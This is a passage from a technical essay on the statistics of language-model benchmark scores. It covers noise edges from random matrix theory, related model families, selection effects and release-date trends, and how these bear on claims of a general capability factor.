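In Ilić's larger table, parallel analysis suggested a second factor, mostly for TruthfulQA. Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.80 with the first and had no clear interpretation. Those are reasonable tests of whether a factor is useful, but they do not show that it is noise. With more than a thousand models, even unimportant factors can be statistically significant.

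Krakauer reports one factor because only the first eigenvalue is above 1. The second eigenvalue is about 0.35 (7% of the variance), which is above the corrected edge of about 0.29. With 19 models, this is weak evidence for a second factor, but even a much stronger second factor would have fallen below the cut-off of 1.

### Epoch AI's correlations and components

The median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI reports comes from 17 benchmarks, although its methods notes mention 15. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The notes give these two figures in reverse order, apparently by mistake.)

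The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests there are narrower factors. If 0.68 represents the general factor, benchmarks in the same category have a residual correlation of about 0.34. The detection formula implies that a table of 17 benchmarks would need nearly 30 models for a category of four to stand out. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, so the correlations may be too imprecise to show such groups.

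Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It included only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has only positive weights. The write-up does not give the number of models that met the criteria, so readers cannot calculate q from it.

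The second component has positive weights on tests of agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights on tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI compared the components with those of random data of the same shape, and judged the second to be borderline and the later ones to be consistent with noise.

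This comparison probably understates the second component because of shadowing. The first component takes up about half the variance, so the threshold was about twice as high as it should have been. A component that just reaches that threshold would be well above the corrected one, and some smaller components might pass too.

The second component is also less certain because Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which can create or enlarge components. In addition, a component that separates two developers' models may arise because the table includes several closely related models from each developer. Epoch AI treats the component as slight evidence about why the general factor exists, which the section on shared progress discusses.

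### The noise baseline in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*

The studies above judge their factors without the Marchenko–Pastur law. Jason Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, uses it as a baseline for whole benchmarks, and *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) applies it to individual questions. Wang's main measure is the participation ratio,

d = p² / Σλᵢ²

which is 1 if one component has all the variance and p if all the eigenvalues are equal. Among the better half of the models on three leaderboards, d is between 2.9 and 4.8. Wang interprets this as the number of independent directions that the benchmarks measure.

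The participation ratio is misleading as a count of factors. The artificial population with forty benchmarks has one factor, but its participation ratio is 3.7 because the variance specific to each benchmark also raises the ratio. A single factor would produce Wang's highest value, 4.80 for twelve benchmarks, if all the correlations were 0.37.

The ratio does put limits on the first eigenvalue. Since no eigenvalue is larger than λ₁, the sum of their squares is at most pλ₁, and so λ₁ is at least p/d. An upper limit follows from assuming that all the other eigenvalues are equal. For Wang's tables, the results are:

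| Table | Benchmarks | Models | d | d if benchmarks were unrelated | Noise edge | First eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 5.9 | 1.24 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| Top half | 6 | 229 | 2.86 | 5.9 | 1.35 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 11.6 | 1.44 | 5.7 to 8.2 |
| Top half | 12 | 148 | 4.80 | 11.2 | 1.65 | 2.5 to 5.1 |
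| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 6.0 | 2.06 | 2.7 to 4.2 |
| Top half | 7 | 19 | 4.74 | 5.3 | 2.58 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Epoch AI data | 31 | 49 | 7.12 | 19.1 | 3.22 | 4.4 to 11.0 |

In all four full tables, the first eigenvalue is above the noise edge. In the top halves it is smaller, and for LiveBench it may be below the edge. The participation ratio for LiveBench's top half is 4.74, compared with about 5.3 for seven unrelated benchmarks and 19 models. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a value this low or lower in about one table in ten. The best models on LiveBench therefore provide almost no evidence of a general factor. Selection may explain this, because picking models by their average score reduces the differences in general level between them.

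Sampling noise also lowers the participation ratio when there are few models. Wang emphasises that the ratio for the Epoch AI data, 7.12, is far below the number of benchmarks, 31. But with 49 models, even 31 unrelated benchmarks would have a ratio of only about 19. When only the best of these 49 models are included, the ratio falls to 5.71, whereas on the leaderboards it rises. Having fewer models could partly explain the fall.

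Wang proposes correcting for noise by computing the ratio from only the eigenvalues above the edge. This edge is not corrected for the first factor, so it is too strict for later ones. One later factor may be real. In the top half of the combined leaderboard, the second component contrasts tests of reasoning and mathematics with tests of knowledge and language. It closely resembles the second component in Ilić and Gignac's data, but both studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard and may share many models. Burnell and colleagues used different models and also separated reasoning from comprehension.

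The contrast could also come from differences in difficulty. Tests of different difficulty can form separate factors even if they measure the same ability, and many models in Ilić and Gignac's data scored close to the maximum on HellaSwag and close to zero on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The section on bounded scores covers this further.

### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

No published study appears to have applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to benchmark scores. The nearest example is *Compression Hacking* (2025), which applies it to the internal representations of language models. The paper argues that shrinkage towards the identity creates a large bias when one eigenvalue dominates, and proposes an alternative.

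Shrinkage towards the identity would change little in the tables above. For the 29 models analysed by Burnell and colleagues, the optimal intensity is about 0.04, which would lower the first eigenvalue from 16.4 to 15.8. For the 591 models analysed by Ilić and Gignac, the optimal intensity is below 0.001.

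## Models that are related or selected

The noise edges for the published tables assume that each model is an independent observation. This assumption fails for fine-tuned models, successive releases, merges (which average the weights of several models) and quantised versions (which store a model's weights less precisely). These models inherit many of their parents' strengths and weaknesses, so their scores partly repeat information already in the table.

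*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models that share the Llama-7B architecture. Developers trained only six from scratch. The other fifteen are fine-tunes of those six, and some are fine-tunes of fine-tunes. A score table with these 21 rows would contain between 6 and 21 independent observations.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related ones in the table. Suppose the n models form equal families of m members, the standardised scores of two siblings correlate at c, and models from different families are unrelated. For estimating correlations between benchmarks, the effective sample size is then

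n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)c²)

The formula for estimating an average score would have c in place of c². A correlation is an average of products of two scores, and sibling models' products are less alike than their scores. Moderately related models therefore make estimates of correlations less unreliable than estimates of averages.

### Fifty models from ten families

Suppose the fifty models in the example with forty benchmarks are five near-copies of each of ten base models. If the copies are exact, the table has only ten different rows, so the dimension ratio q rises from 0.8 to 4 and the edge for pure noise rises from 3.59 to 9.

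A first eigenvalue near 21 is still far above the edge, although its random error grows from about 2.0 to about 4.6. Suppose an analyst also reports a second factor with an eigenvalue of 4. This would be well above the edge with fifty independent models, but with ten it is below both the uncorrected edge of 9 and the edge corrected for the general factor, 4.5.

With only ten rows, these edges are a rough guide at best. After subtracting the column means, a table with ten different rows has at most nine eigenvalues above zero. If the general factor accounts for 21 of the total variance of 40, the other eight sum to 19, so the second eigenvalue must be at least 2.4 whatever the data are. By the Tracy–Widom formulas, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 3.9 in a typical sample and above 4.7 in 5% of samples. These formulas are also approximate here, but by them too, noise could easily produce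 an eigenvalue of 4.

Real siblings are not exact copies, and random matrix theory can handle intermediate cases. Bun and colleagues describe a general model in which the sample matrix is

C^(1/2) X B Xᵀ C^(1/2)

Here X is pure noise, C contains the true correlations between stocks, and B describes how the trading days are related. For a score table, B contains the correlations between models. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, the noise edge is the smallest value of

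qx + x · average of t/(x − t)

over all x larger than the largest t, where the t's are the eigenvalues of B. Ten families of five give ten eigenvalues of 1 + 4c and forty of 1 − c. The results are:

| Correlation between siblings (c) | Effective sample size | Noise edge | Edge after removing the general factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 3.59 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 4.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5.85 | 2.93 |
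| 0.7 | 17 | 7.09 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 8.36 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.00 | 4.50 |

The second eigenvalue of 4 would count as signal if siblings correlated at 0.7, but not if they correlated at 0.9. Putting the effective sample size into the ordinary formula is a reasonable shortcut, but the resulting edge is somewhat too low (5.13 instead of 5.85 for c = 0.5).

Related models also make weak factors harder to find. A group of five benchmarks needs a residual correlation above 0.50 to be detectable with ten independent rows, compared with 0.22 with fifty rows. With ten rows, a group of three would be undetectable even if its benchmarks were nearly identical.

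### When a family looks like a factor

When all the families are the same size, they raise the noise edge. One large family among otherwise independent models can instead produce a separate eigenvalue. Ding and Yang (2019), in *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components*, proved that large eigenvalues of B create outliers in the sample just as large eigenvalues of C do. In the simplest case, a family of m models stands out if

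(m − 1)c > 1/√q

This mirrors the condition for a group of benchmarks, (m − 1)r > √q. With forty benchmarks and fifty models, three sibling models are enough if their correlations with each other are above 0.56.

Suppose that five of the fifty models are versions of one model, with deviations from the general factor that correlate at 0.9, and the other 45 are independent. The five related models then produce a second eigenvalue of about 2.4, well above the corrected edge of 1.79, even though the population has only one factor. That is nearly as large as the eigenvalue of 2.5 used earlier as an example of a real second factor.

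Ding and Yang show that the eigenvectors help distinguish the two cases. If the factor comes from the benchmarks, its estimated weights point towards the true ones. If it comes from related models, the benchmark weights are spread out as if at random, and the models' scores on the component are concentrated in the family. In the example, the five siblings would account for roughly two-thirds of the sum of squared scores. The models' scores are a more practical check than the benchmark weights, because people can usually find an interpretation even for random weights.

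Some published factors have this pattern. The reasoning factor of Burnell and colleagues depends mostly on two versions of one OpenAI model, and five Claude models score highest on Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component. These Claude models may have an unusual profile of abilities, but they are much weaker evidence of a general dimension than five unrelated models with the same profile would be.

Ding and Yang's model assumes that siblings are equally similar on every benchmark. This is doubtful for AI models, since a model fine-tuned for coding may match its parent on factual knowledge but not on coding.

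### How few independent models would be enough?

Few studies report how their models are related, so their effective sample sizes are unknown. We can still ask how small the effective sample would have to be before a reported component fell to the noise edge. For an eigenvalue λ and a noise variance σ², the break-even number of models is

n = p / (√(λ/σ²) − 1)²

For the published tables, this gives:

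| Component | Benchmarks | Models | Eigenvalue | Break-even number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues, first | 27 | 29 | 16.4 | 3 |
| Burnell and colleagues, second | 27 | 29 | at least 2.9 | at most 10 |
| Maimon and colleagues, first | 44 | 60 | at least 6.0 | at most 21 |
| Ilić and Gignac, first | 12 | 591 | 9.1 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, second | 12 | 591 | 1.03 | 13 |
| Krakauer, first | 5 | 19 | 4.5 | 4 |
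| Krakauer, second | 5 | 19 | 0.35 | 11 |

The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but the difference between first and second components is clear. Relatedness would have to be extreme to explain the first components. Krakauer's second component would disappear if the 19 models were worth 11 independent ones, which is quite plausible. Ilić and Gignac's second component looks safer, because the 591 models would have to be worth only 13 independent ones for it to disappear. However, if every test had as much leftover variance as the one with the most, that number would be about 120. None of these figures rules out that one large family produced the component.

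### Related models on a large leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 4,287 submissions to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks. Many submissions are fine-tunes, merges or quantised versions of a few base models. The researchers warn that counting such related models as independent observations, known as pseudo-replication, "inflates precision and biases structure toward dominant families".

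The submissions come from 119 architecture generations, or 54 families if the architectures are grouped more broadly. If each family counted as one independent model, the noise edge would be 1.78. In Wang's table of 458 models from this leaderboard, the first eigenvalue is between 3.2 and 4.3. Even with an effective sample size of ten, the edge would be only 3.15, so relatedness alone can't explain the general factor on this leaderboard.

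Hardy and colleagues also compared six accounts of how the answers to individual questions are correlated. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies the factors in advance and tests how well they reproduce the observed correlations:

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
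| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus separate benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better. CFI measures the improvement over assuming no correlations, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. AUC measures how well the structure separates right from wrong answers in data not used for fitting, and 0.5 is chance level.

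The structure with unrelated benchmark factors predicts answers well but fails to reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations best but predicts poorly, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues consider the ordinary bifactor structure the best compromise. None of the six structures meets the usual standard for CFI, but they argue that fixed standards are unreliable for data sets this large.

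They also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The CFI of the bifactor structure fell by only about 0.05, which means that much of its good fit comes from its flexibility and not from the benchmark labels. They caution that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

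Hardy and colleagues repeated this comparison with 400 random selections of questions, but they did not resample model families. Their results show that the general factor does not depend on the choice of questions, but provide little evidence about whether it depends on a few popular base models.

A separate analysis divides the variance of the benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43%. The model's submitter accounts for 8.6%, more than its architecture (4.2%) or its type of tuning and deployment (1.9%). The rest comes from interactions among these sources and from unexplained variance. The submitter category also includes whether the model is still available and probably reflects differences in data and training methods, so the 8.6% does not measure the submitters' skill.

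These shares give a rough estimate of how similar siblings are. Standardising the columns removes the differences in difficulty, which leaves 57% of the variance. Two submissions with the same submitter and architecture generation share about 25 of those 57 points, which implies a correlation of 0.44. If their tuning and deployment also match, the correlation is about 0.74. For ten families of five, the effective sample size would be about 28 in the first case and 16 in the second. Treating ten families of five as only ten independent models is therefore pessimistic, but leaderboard families are often much larger.

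In their final analysis, Hardy and colleagues adjust for who submitted each model, and the general factor remains strongly related to model size. But the adjustment treats fine-tunes of the same base model as independent if different people submitted them, so it removes only part of the pseudo-replication.

### A correlation that changes sign

Selecting which models to include can make a correlation misleading, even if the models are independent. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compares MATH, a test of competition mathematics, with MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, on the same leaderboard. Across 4,576 models, the rank correlation is about +0.5, but among 188 models with published scores on individual subtasks, it is −0.64.

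Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the difference. The 95% interval for the smaller set runs from −0.71 to −0.54, about the width expected for 188 independent models. Even if the 188 models carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error would be about 0.28, a quarter of the difference.

All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively in the full leaderboard. Among the 188 selected models, six pairs correlate clearly negatively, and MATH correlates negatively with three of the other five benchmarks. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both. For MATH and MuSR, this limit is about 0.87 in the full leaderboard and 0.42 among the 188 models, so a single score could represent both benchmarks well only in the full leaderboard.

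Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. Larger models do better on both benchmarks, which creates a positive correlation when a table includes a wide range of sizes. The smaller set consists mostly of large models.

I think this explanation is incomplete. Controlling for size hardly changes the correlation among the 188 models, which stays at −0.63. In the full leaderboard, the correlation remains positive after the same adjustment, at +0.32, and it is positive in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao examined, including those defined by size. They acknowledge that selection or training style may have an additional effect among the 188 models.

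Selection can change a correlation in several ways, the simplest of which is by narrowing the range of general ability. In the artificial population, two benchmarks correlate at 0.5. Among models with only a quarter of the original variance in general ability, they correlate at 0.2. The correlation approaches zero as the models become more alike in general ability, but it never becomes negative.

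Selecting models by their scores can make the correlation between benchmarks negative. If a model needs a high average to be included, a weak mathematics score must be offset by a strong score elsewhere. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5, and someone keeps only the top tenth of models by their average on the two. The variance of the sum of the scores falls sharply while the variance of their difference stays the same, so the correlation drops to about −0.33. Even if the 188 models were the top 4% on exactly these two benchmarks, the correlation would be only about −0.43, so selection for high scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

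The smaller set may also mix models with different training. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models that used a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, did better on MATH and worse on MuSR after accounting for the general factor. If the 188 models differ little in general level but a lot in tuning, this contrast could dominate. This is only a guess, because Sha and Zhao did not test it.

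### Which population does a general factor describe?

Each correlation can be correct for its own set of models. They conflict when someone generalises from either set to "AI models". A general factor describes differences within a population, so anyone making a claim about one should name the population.

A population of everything that people upload to a leaderboard includes many small and weak models, so the general factor will be strong. But popular base models count once for every fine-tune, so their influence depends on what hobbyists like to modify. Hardy and colleagues note that the leaderboard's models do not represent all language models. Restricting the population to the leading models of one year narrows the range of ability, which can lower the correlations. In the example with forty benchmarks, lowering every correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the first true eigenvalue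 from 20.5 to 8.8.

A general factor estimated from the full range of models is relevant to someone choosing between a small model and a large one, but it could be quite misleading for someone choosing among leading models. Neither the noise edge nor shrinkage can correct for this, because both treat the table as a random sample from the population of interest. Adding more models selected in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe the wrong population.

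### Keeping one model per family

The simplest way to handle related models is to keep one from each family. The ordinary noise edge is then approximately right, as long as the families are independent of each other. A study of 24 models, discussed in the section on bounded scores, repeated its analysis without sibling models.

How much information is lost by keeping one model per family depends on how similar the siblings are. If they are exact copies, nothing is lost. If they correlate at 0.5, fifty models from ten families carry as much information as 25 independent ones, and keeping one per family leaves only ten. This would leave enough models on a leaderboard with 54 families and six benchmarks, but probably not in a table with 29 models and 27 benchmarks. The analyst should choose the models at random or by a rule set in advance, because keeping the best one from each family would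 add a new selection effect.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a family. *Independence Tests for Language Models* compares the models' weights, which requires access to them. For closed models, analysts can use PhyloLM, a method described in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's response as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. The paper finds that PhyloLM and its own measure rank pairs of models differently, so it is worth checking whether a result holds under more than one definition of a family.

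### Resampling whole families

Another remedy is to keep all the models but calculate the uncertainty differently. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random, with replacement, to build a new table of the same size. It then recalculates the eigenvalues and repeats the process many times to measure how much they vary. Because it draws siblings separately, it treats them as independent. With five exact copies of each model, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

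Resampling whole families avoids this error. The analyst picks ten families at random, with replacement, and includes every model in each one. If a second component disappears whenever a particular family is missing from the sample, the component depends on that family.

This method also needs a reasonable number of families. A resample of ten families contains only about 6.5 distinct families on average, so its eigenvalues are noisier than the originals. Resampling shows how stable a component is but does not provide a noise edge.

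Parallel analysis needs a similar change, because shuffling individual scores destroys the resemblance between models in the same family and makes the threshold too low. If the families are of equal size, the analyst can subtract the general factor and then shuffle whole families as blocks within each column. This breaks the links between benchmarks but preserves the resemblance within families.

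### Correlations within and between families

A more ambitious approach estimates separate correlations within and between families. Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model that gives each language one component shared by its family and another of its own. In its example, two grammatical features correlate across language families, but the data are inconclusive about whether they also correlate within families.

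A correlation between model families shows whether developers who build models that are good at mathematics also tend to build models that are good at coding. A correlation within families shows whether fine-tuning that improves mathematics also improves coding. The two could have opposite signs, and an ordinary correlation mixes them in proportions that depend on which models are in the table.

Separating covariance between model families from covariance within them is difficult when there are many benchmarks. *Spiked covariances and principal components analysis in high-dimensional random effects models* (2018) studies this problem with examples such as pairs of identical twins. It shows that a strong component at one level can distort the estimated eigenvalues and eigenvectors at the other, and it proposes a correction. *Principal components in linear mixed models with general bulk* (2019)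 extends the theory to more general designs. These methods need many families with several models in each. Leaderboards of open models can provide such data much more easily than tables of the few leading models.

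## Shared progress over time

Random matrix theory and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage assume that the rows of a table are drawn from one unchanging population. AI models violate this assumption because later models score higher on nearly everything. Among the 19 models with complete scores that Krakauer analysed, a linear trend in release date explains 47% of the variance on the mathematics test GSM8K and 72% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH.

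Finance mostly avoids this problem by correlating returns, which are changes in price, instead of prices. The prices of most stocks rise over several decades, so they would correlate strongly even if the companies had little in common. A benchmark score is more like a price than a return because it includes all the progress made by earlier models.

### Release date in place of ability

Suppose that forty benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores rise over time, and that release date explains half of the variance of each one. If tᵢ is the standardised release date of model i, its score on benchmark j is

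score = √0.5 · tᵢ + √0.5 · eᵢⱼ

This is the formula for the artificial population, with release date replacing the general level. Every true correlation is therefore 0.5, so one true eigenvalue is again 20.5 and the other thirty-nine are 0.5.

This population and one with a real general ability have the same true correlation matrix, so a cut-off, shrinkage or more models cannot distinguish them. The analyst needs information from outside the matrix, starting with the models' release dates.

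It is realistic to assume that release date explains half the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. A straight-line fit to release date explained 48% of the variance in the first factor, and an S-shaped curve explained 51%. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

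### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. The release-date example is an extreme version of the contingent explanation.

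Progress in AI has been both narrow and broad. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas language models trained to predict web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Experiments would provide the best evidence. If a model trained only on competition mathematics also improved at translation and planning, that would favour the deep explanation over the contingent one, in which each improvement needs its own training data. Epoch AI points out that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, such as training environments for particular industries, and considers this stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than the "Claudiness" component in its own data. But the specialised data could still be producing broad improvements.

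Epoch AI also suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on. If the deep explanation is right, scores on such a test should follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which makes weak generalisation look more common than it is. The near-zero correlation for the image version of Raven's matrices is one such result, but it comes from only ten models.

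If the contingent explanation is right, capabilities can all keep improving, but only while developers have the resources to work on each one.

### Spearman and Thomson

Psychologists have had a similar debate about human intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between mental tests could arise without Spearman's general intelligence. In his account, the mind has many small, independent abilities, later called bonds. Each test draws on many of them, and two tests correlate because they share some bonds.

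Suppose each test uses a random half of a very large pool of equally important bonds. Any two tests then share half of the bonds that each one uses, so they correlate at 0.5. Forty such tests have the same correlation matrix as the artificial population and the release-date example.

Krakauer mentions two later theories of this type. In process overlap theory, different tests require some of the same mental processes. In mutualism, abilities start out separate but help each other develop.

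Thomson's account seems quite plausible for language models, since a coding task and a science question both require a model to follow instructions, recall facts and keep track of intermediate results. The account falls between Epoch AI's two explanations because it assumes no single ability but still allows training on one task to help with others. If it is right, the gain on another benchmark should depend on how many bonds that benchmark shares with the one the developer trained for. Every benchmark that depends on a single ability should improve if there is one, even those otherwise unlike the training task.

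Among models of the same age, benchmarks with common bonds would still correlate, as in Thomson's account, but benchmarks that share only a time trend, as in the release-date example, would not.

### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

If developers start to specialise, the general factor should weaken. Krakauer argues that this has happened. The full data set covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the cells filled. For the comparison over time, Krakauer divided the models with complete scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval into four periods. The last column below gives the edge for pure noise as a share of the total variance:

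| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Noise edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 116% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 73% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 100% |

Krakauer attributes the 92% peak to a time when all developers were scaling up the same kind of model, and the later fall to specialisation, including the arrival of reasoning models.

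The 64% figure comes from four models, so at most three eigenvalues are above zero. They must add up to 4, and the noise edge is also 4, so no component could count as signal. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a significance test.

The low average correlation of 0.43 is also weak evidence of a change. With four models, a true correlation of 0.90 produces sample values from about −0.45 to above 0.99 in 95% of cases. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period as a possible sign of a second factor. This eigenvalue is only 1.41 when the eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 4, and unrelated benchmarks would typically give about 1.2.

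The two middle periods allow a better comparison. With GPQA Diamond added and seven models in each period, the first component falls from 92% to 77%. Both values are significantly above what shuffled data produce, so both periods have a general factor. Krakauer interprets the 15-point fall as a real divergence between models. However, the large-sample formula for equal correlations gives standard errors of about 4 and 11 points for the two values, so the fall is only about 1.3 times its own standard error.

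Krakauer argues that shared progress cannot explain the fall because each period covers only a few months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. Scores had more time to rise together in the earlier period, which could account for some of its higher figure.

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release, recalculated the first component's share at each step, and tested the resulting series for a break. The test showed one in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004. But as Krakauer notes, each value is calculated from the same models as the previous one plus one more, so the series changes smoothly even if nothing has happened. The p-value comes from comparing the series with random reorderings of its values, which are much less smooth, so it is too small. The share stayed above 90% throughout. The general factor may have weakened, but these data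 can't establish that.

### Comparing eigenvectors between two periods

Researchers in finance have enough data to test whether correlations change. One way is to compute the eigenvectors separately for two periods and compare them. Even if the true correlations stay the same, sampling noise in each period will keep the two sets from matching exactly. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (2016) gives formulas for how closely they should match in that case, and proposes a test based on the difference between the expected and observed match.

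Bun and colleagues applied the test to 300 American stocks, comparing 1,200 trading days from 2004 to 2008 with 1,200 from 2008 to 2013. They drew 600 days at random from each period, so that q = 0.5, computed the squared overlaps between the two sets of eigenvectors, and repeated this 100 times. The overlaps agreed well with the theory in the bulk but not for the largest eigenvalues, and the market eigenvector was the furthest off. Setting q somewhat above its actual value improved the fit for the smallest eigenvalues but did not fix the mismatch for the largest. Bun and colleagues suggest that needing a higher q could itself be a sign that the correlations change.

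Part of the mismatch may come from the formula. Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025), in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, extended the test to overlapping periods. On simulated returns with constant correlations, the theory fitted well except at the largest eigenvalues, which are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate. On real returns, the disagreement was much larger and grew as the periods shared fewer days. They conclude that the true correlations change considerably over about 600 trading days, but warn that small samples and extreme returns can produce similar effects.

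Other evidence suggests that the leading eigenvectors change, and *Eigenvector dynamics* (2011) estimates that they do so over about two years. They are less stable than they would be if the true correlations were constant, but more stable than the other eigenvectors. In *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, the eigenvectors with the three or four largest eigenvalues strongly resembled their earlier versions for up to a year.

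An analyst could split the example's fifty models into the 25 earliest and the 25 latest. If the true correlations were the same in both halves, the squared overlap between the halves' first eigenvectors should be about 0.92. A much lower value would suggest that the general factor had changed. For a second factor with a true eigenvalue of 2.0, the expected overlap is only about 0.27, so the test could show very little about whether that factor had changed.

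This test would not detect the problem in the release-date example. The true first eigenvector weights all benchmarks equally in both halves, so the estimated eigenvectors would match about as well as sampling noise allows. However, the correlations within each half would fall. If the release dates are evenly spread, each half has a quarter of the original variance in date, and the true correlations drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

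### Removing the date trend

The most direct remedy is to fit a trend line to each benchmark and correlate the residuals, which show how far each model is above or below the level expected for its release date. If date explains shares D₁ and D₂ of the variance of two benchmarks whose scores both rise over time, their correlation is

r = √(D₁D₂) + √((1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)) · r′

where r′ is the correlation between the residuals. In the release-date example r′ is zero, so the whole general factor disappears.

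In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations among the five benchmarks remain positive after removing the time trend, with an average of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. If date explains about 60% of the variance of a typical benchmark, the ordinary correlation would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.88, with about two-thirds of it coming from the shared time trend.

The fall from 90% to 77% understates the effect of the trend because the two percentages refer to different totals. The residuals contain only about 40% of the original variance, so their first component accounts for about 31% of the original variance.

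When Zhu removed the trend from the 96 configurations, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7. With one configuration for each of 89 base models, the drop was 24.1 points. These shares are unstable because they depend on how the analysis divides the variance among three factors. Before the adjustment, the second factor had a variance of 2.34, but the second eigenvalue of the same correlation matrix was 0.91, so the analysis must have assigned some of the general factor's variance to the second factor.

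A general factor that remains after this adjustment could still have a mundane cause, such as model size. At any given time, developers offer both large and small models, and the large ones are better at most things. Kearns made the equivalent adjustment for model size, using 19 tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Analysts cannot easily adjust for size among leading models, because developers rarely publish their sizes. For 58 models with known training compute, Zhu found that adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Two predictors always explain at least as much variance as one, so the smaller drop is another sign that the share is a poor measure.

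Removing the trend can also remove a real general ability. Suppose one ability explains half the variance of each of forty benchmarks, as in the deep explanation. If developers improve it steadily, so that release date explains 80% of its variance, removing the trend lowers the correlations from 0.5 to 0.17 and the first true eigenvalue from 20.5 to 7.5. An analyst might conclude that most of the general factor was an artefact of time, even though the single ability caused all of it. Zhu also notes that the part of the scores that follows release date includes real progress.

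The adjustment can also remove too little. Progress is rarely linear, and if scores on many benchmarks accelerate at the same time, the residuals will still rise and fall together.

### Comparing models of similar age

Another option is to analyse only models released within a few months of each other, which requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. Zhu recommends such comparisons for buyers choosing between current models.

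In the release-date example, the true correlations would be only 0.09 within a period that had a tenth of the original variance in date. If the general factor had nothing to do with date, they would still be 0.5, so the two cases are easy to distinguish with enough models. With ten models, however, the edge for pure noise is about 9 and the first true eigenvalue in the release-date case would be 4.5, so the analyst probably could not detect the small remaining factor.

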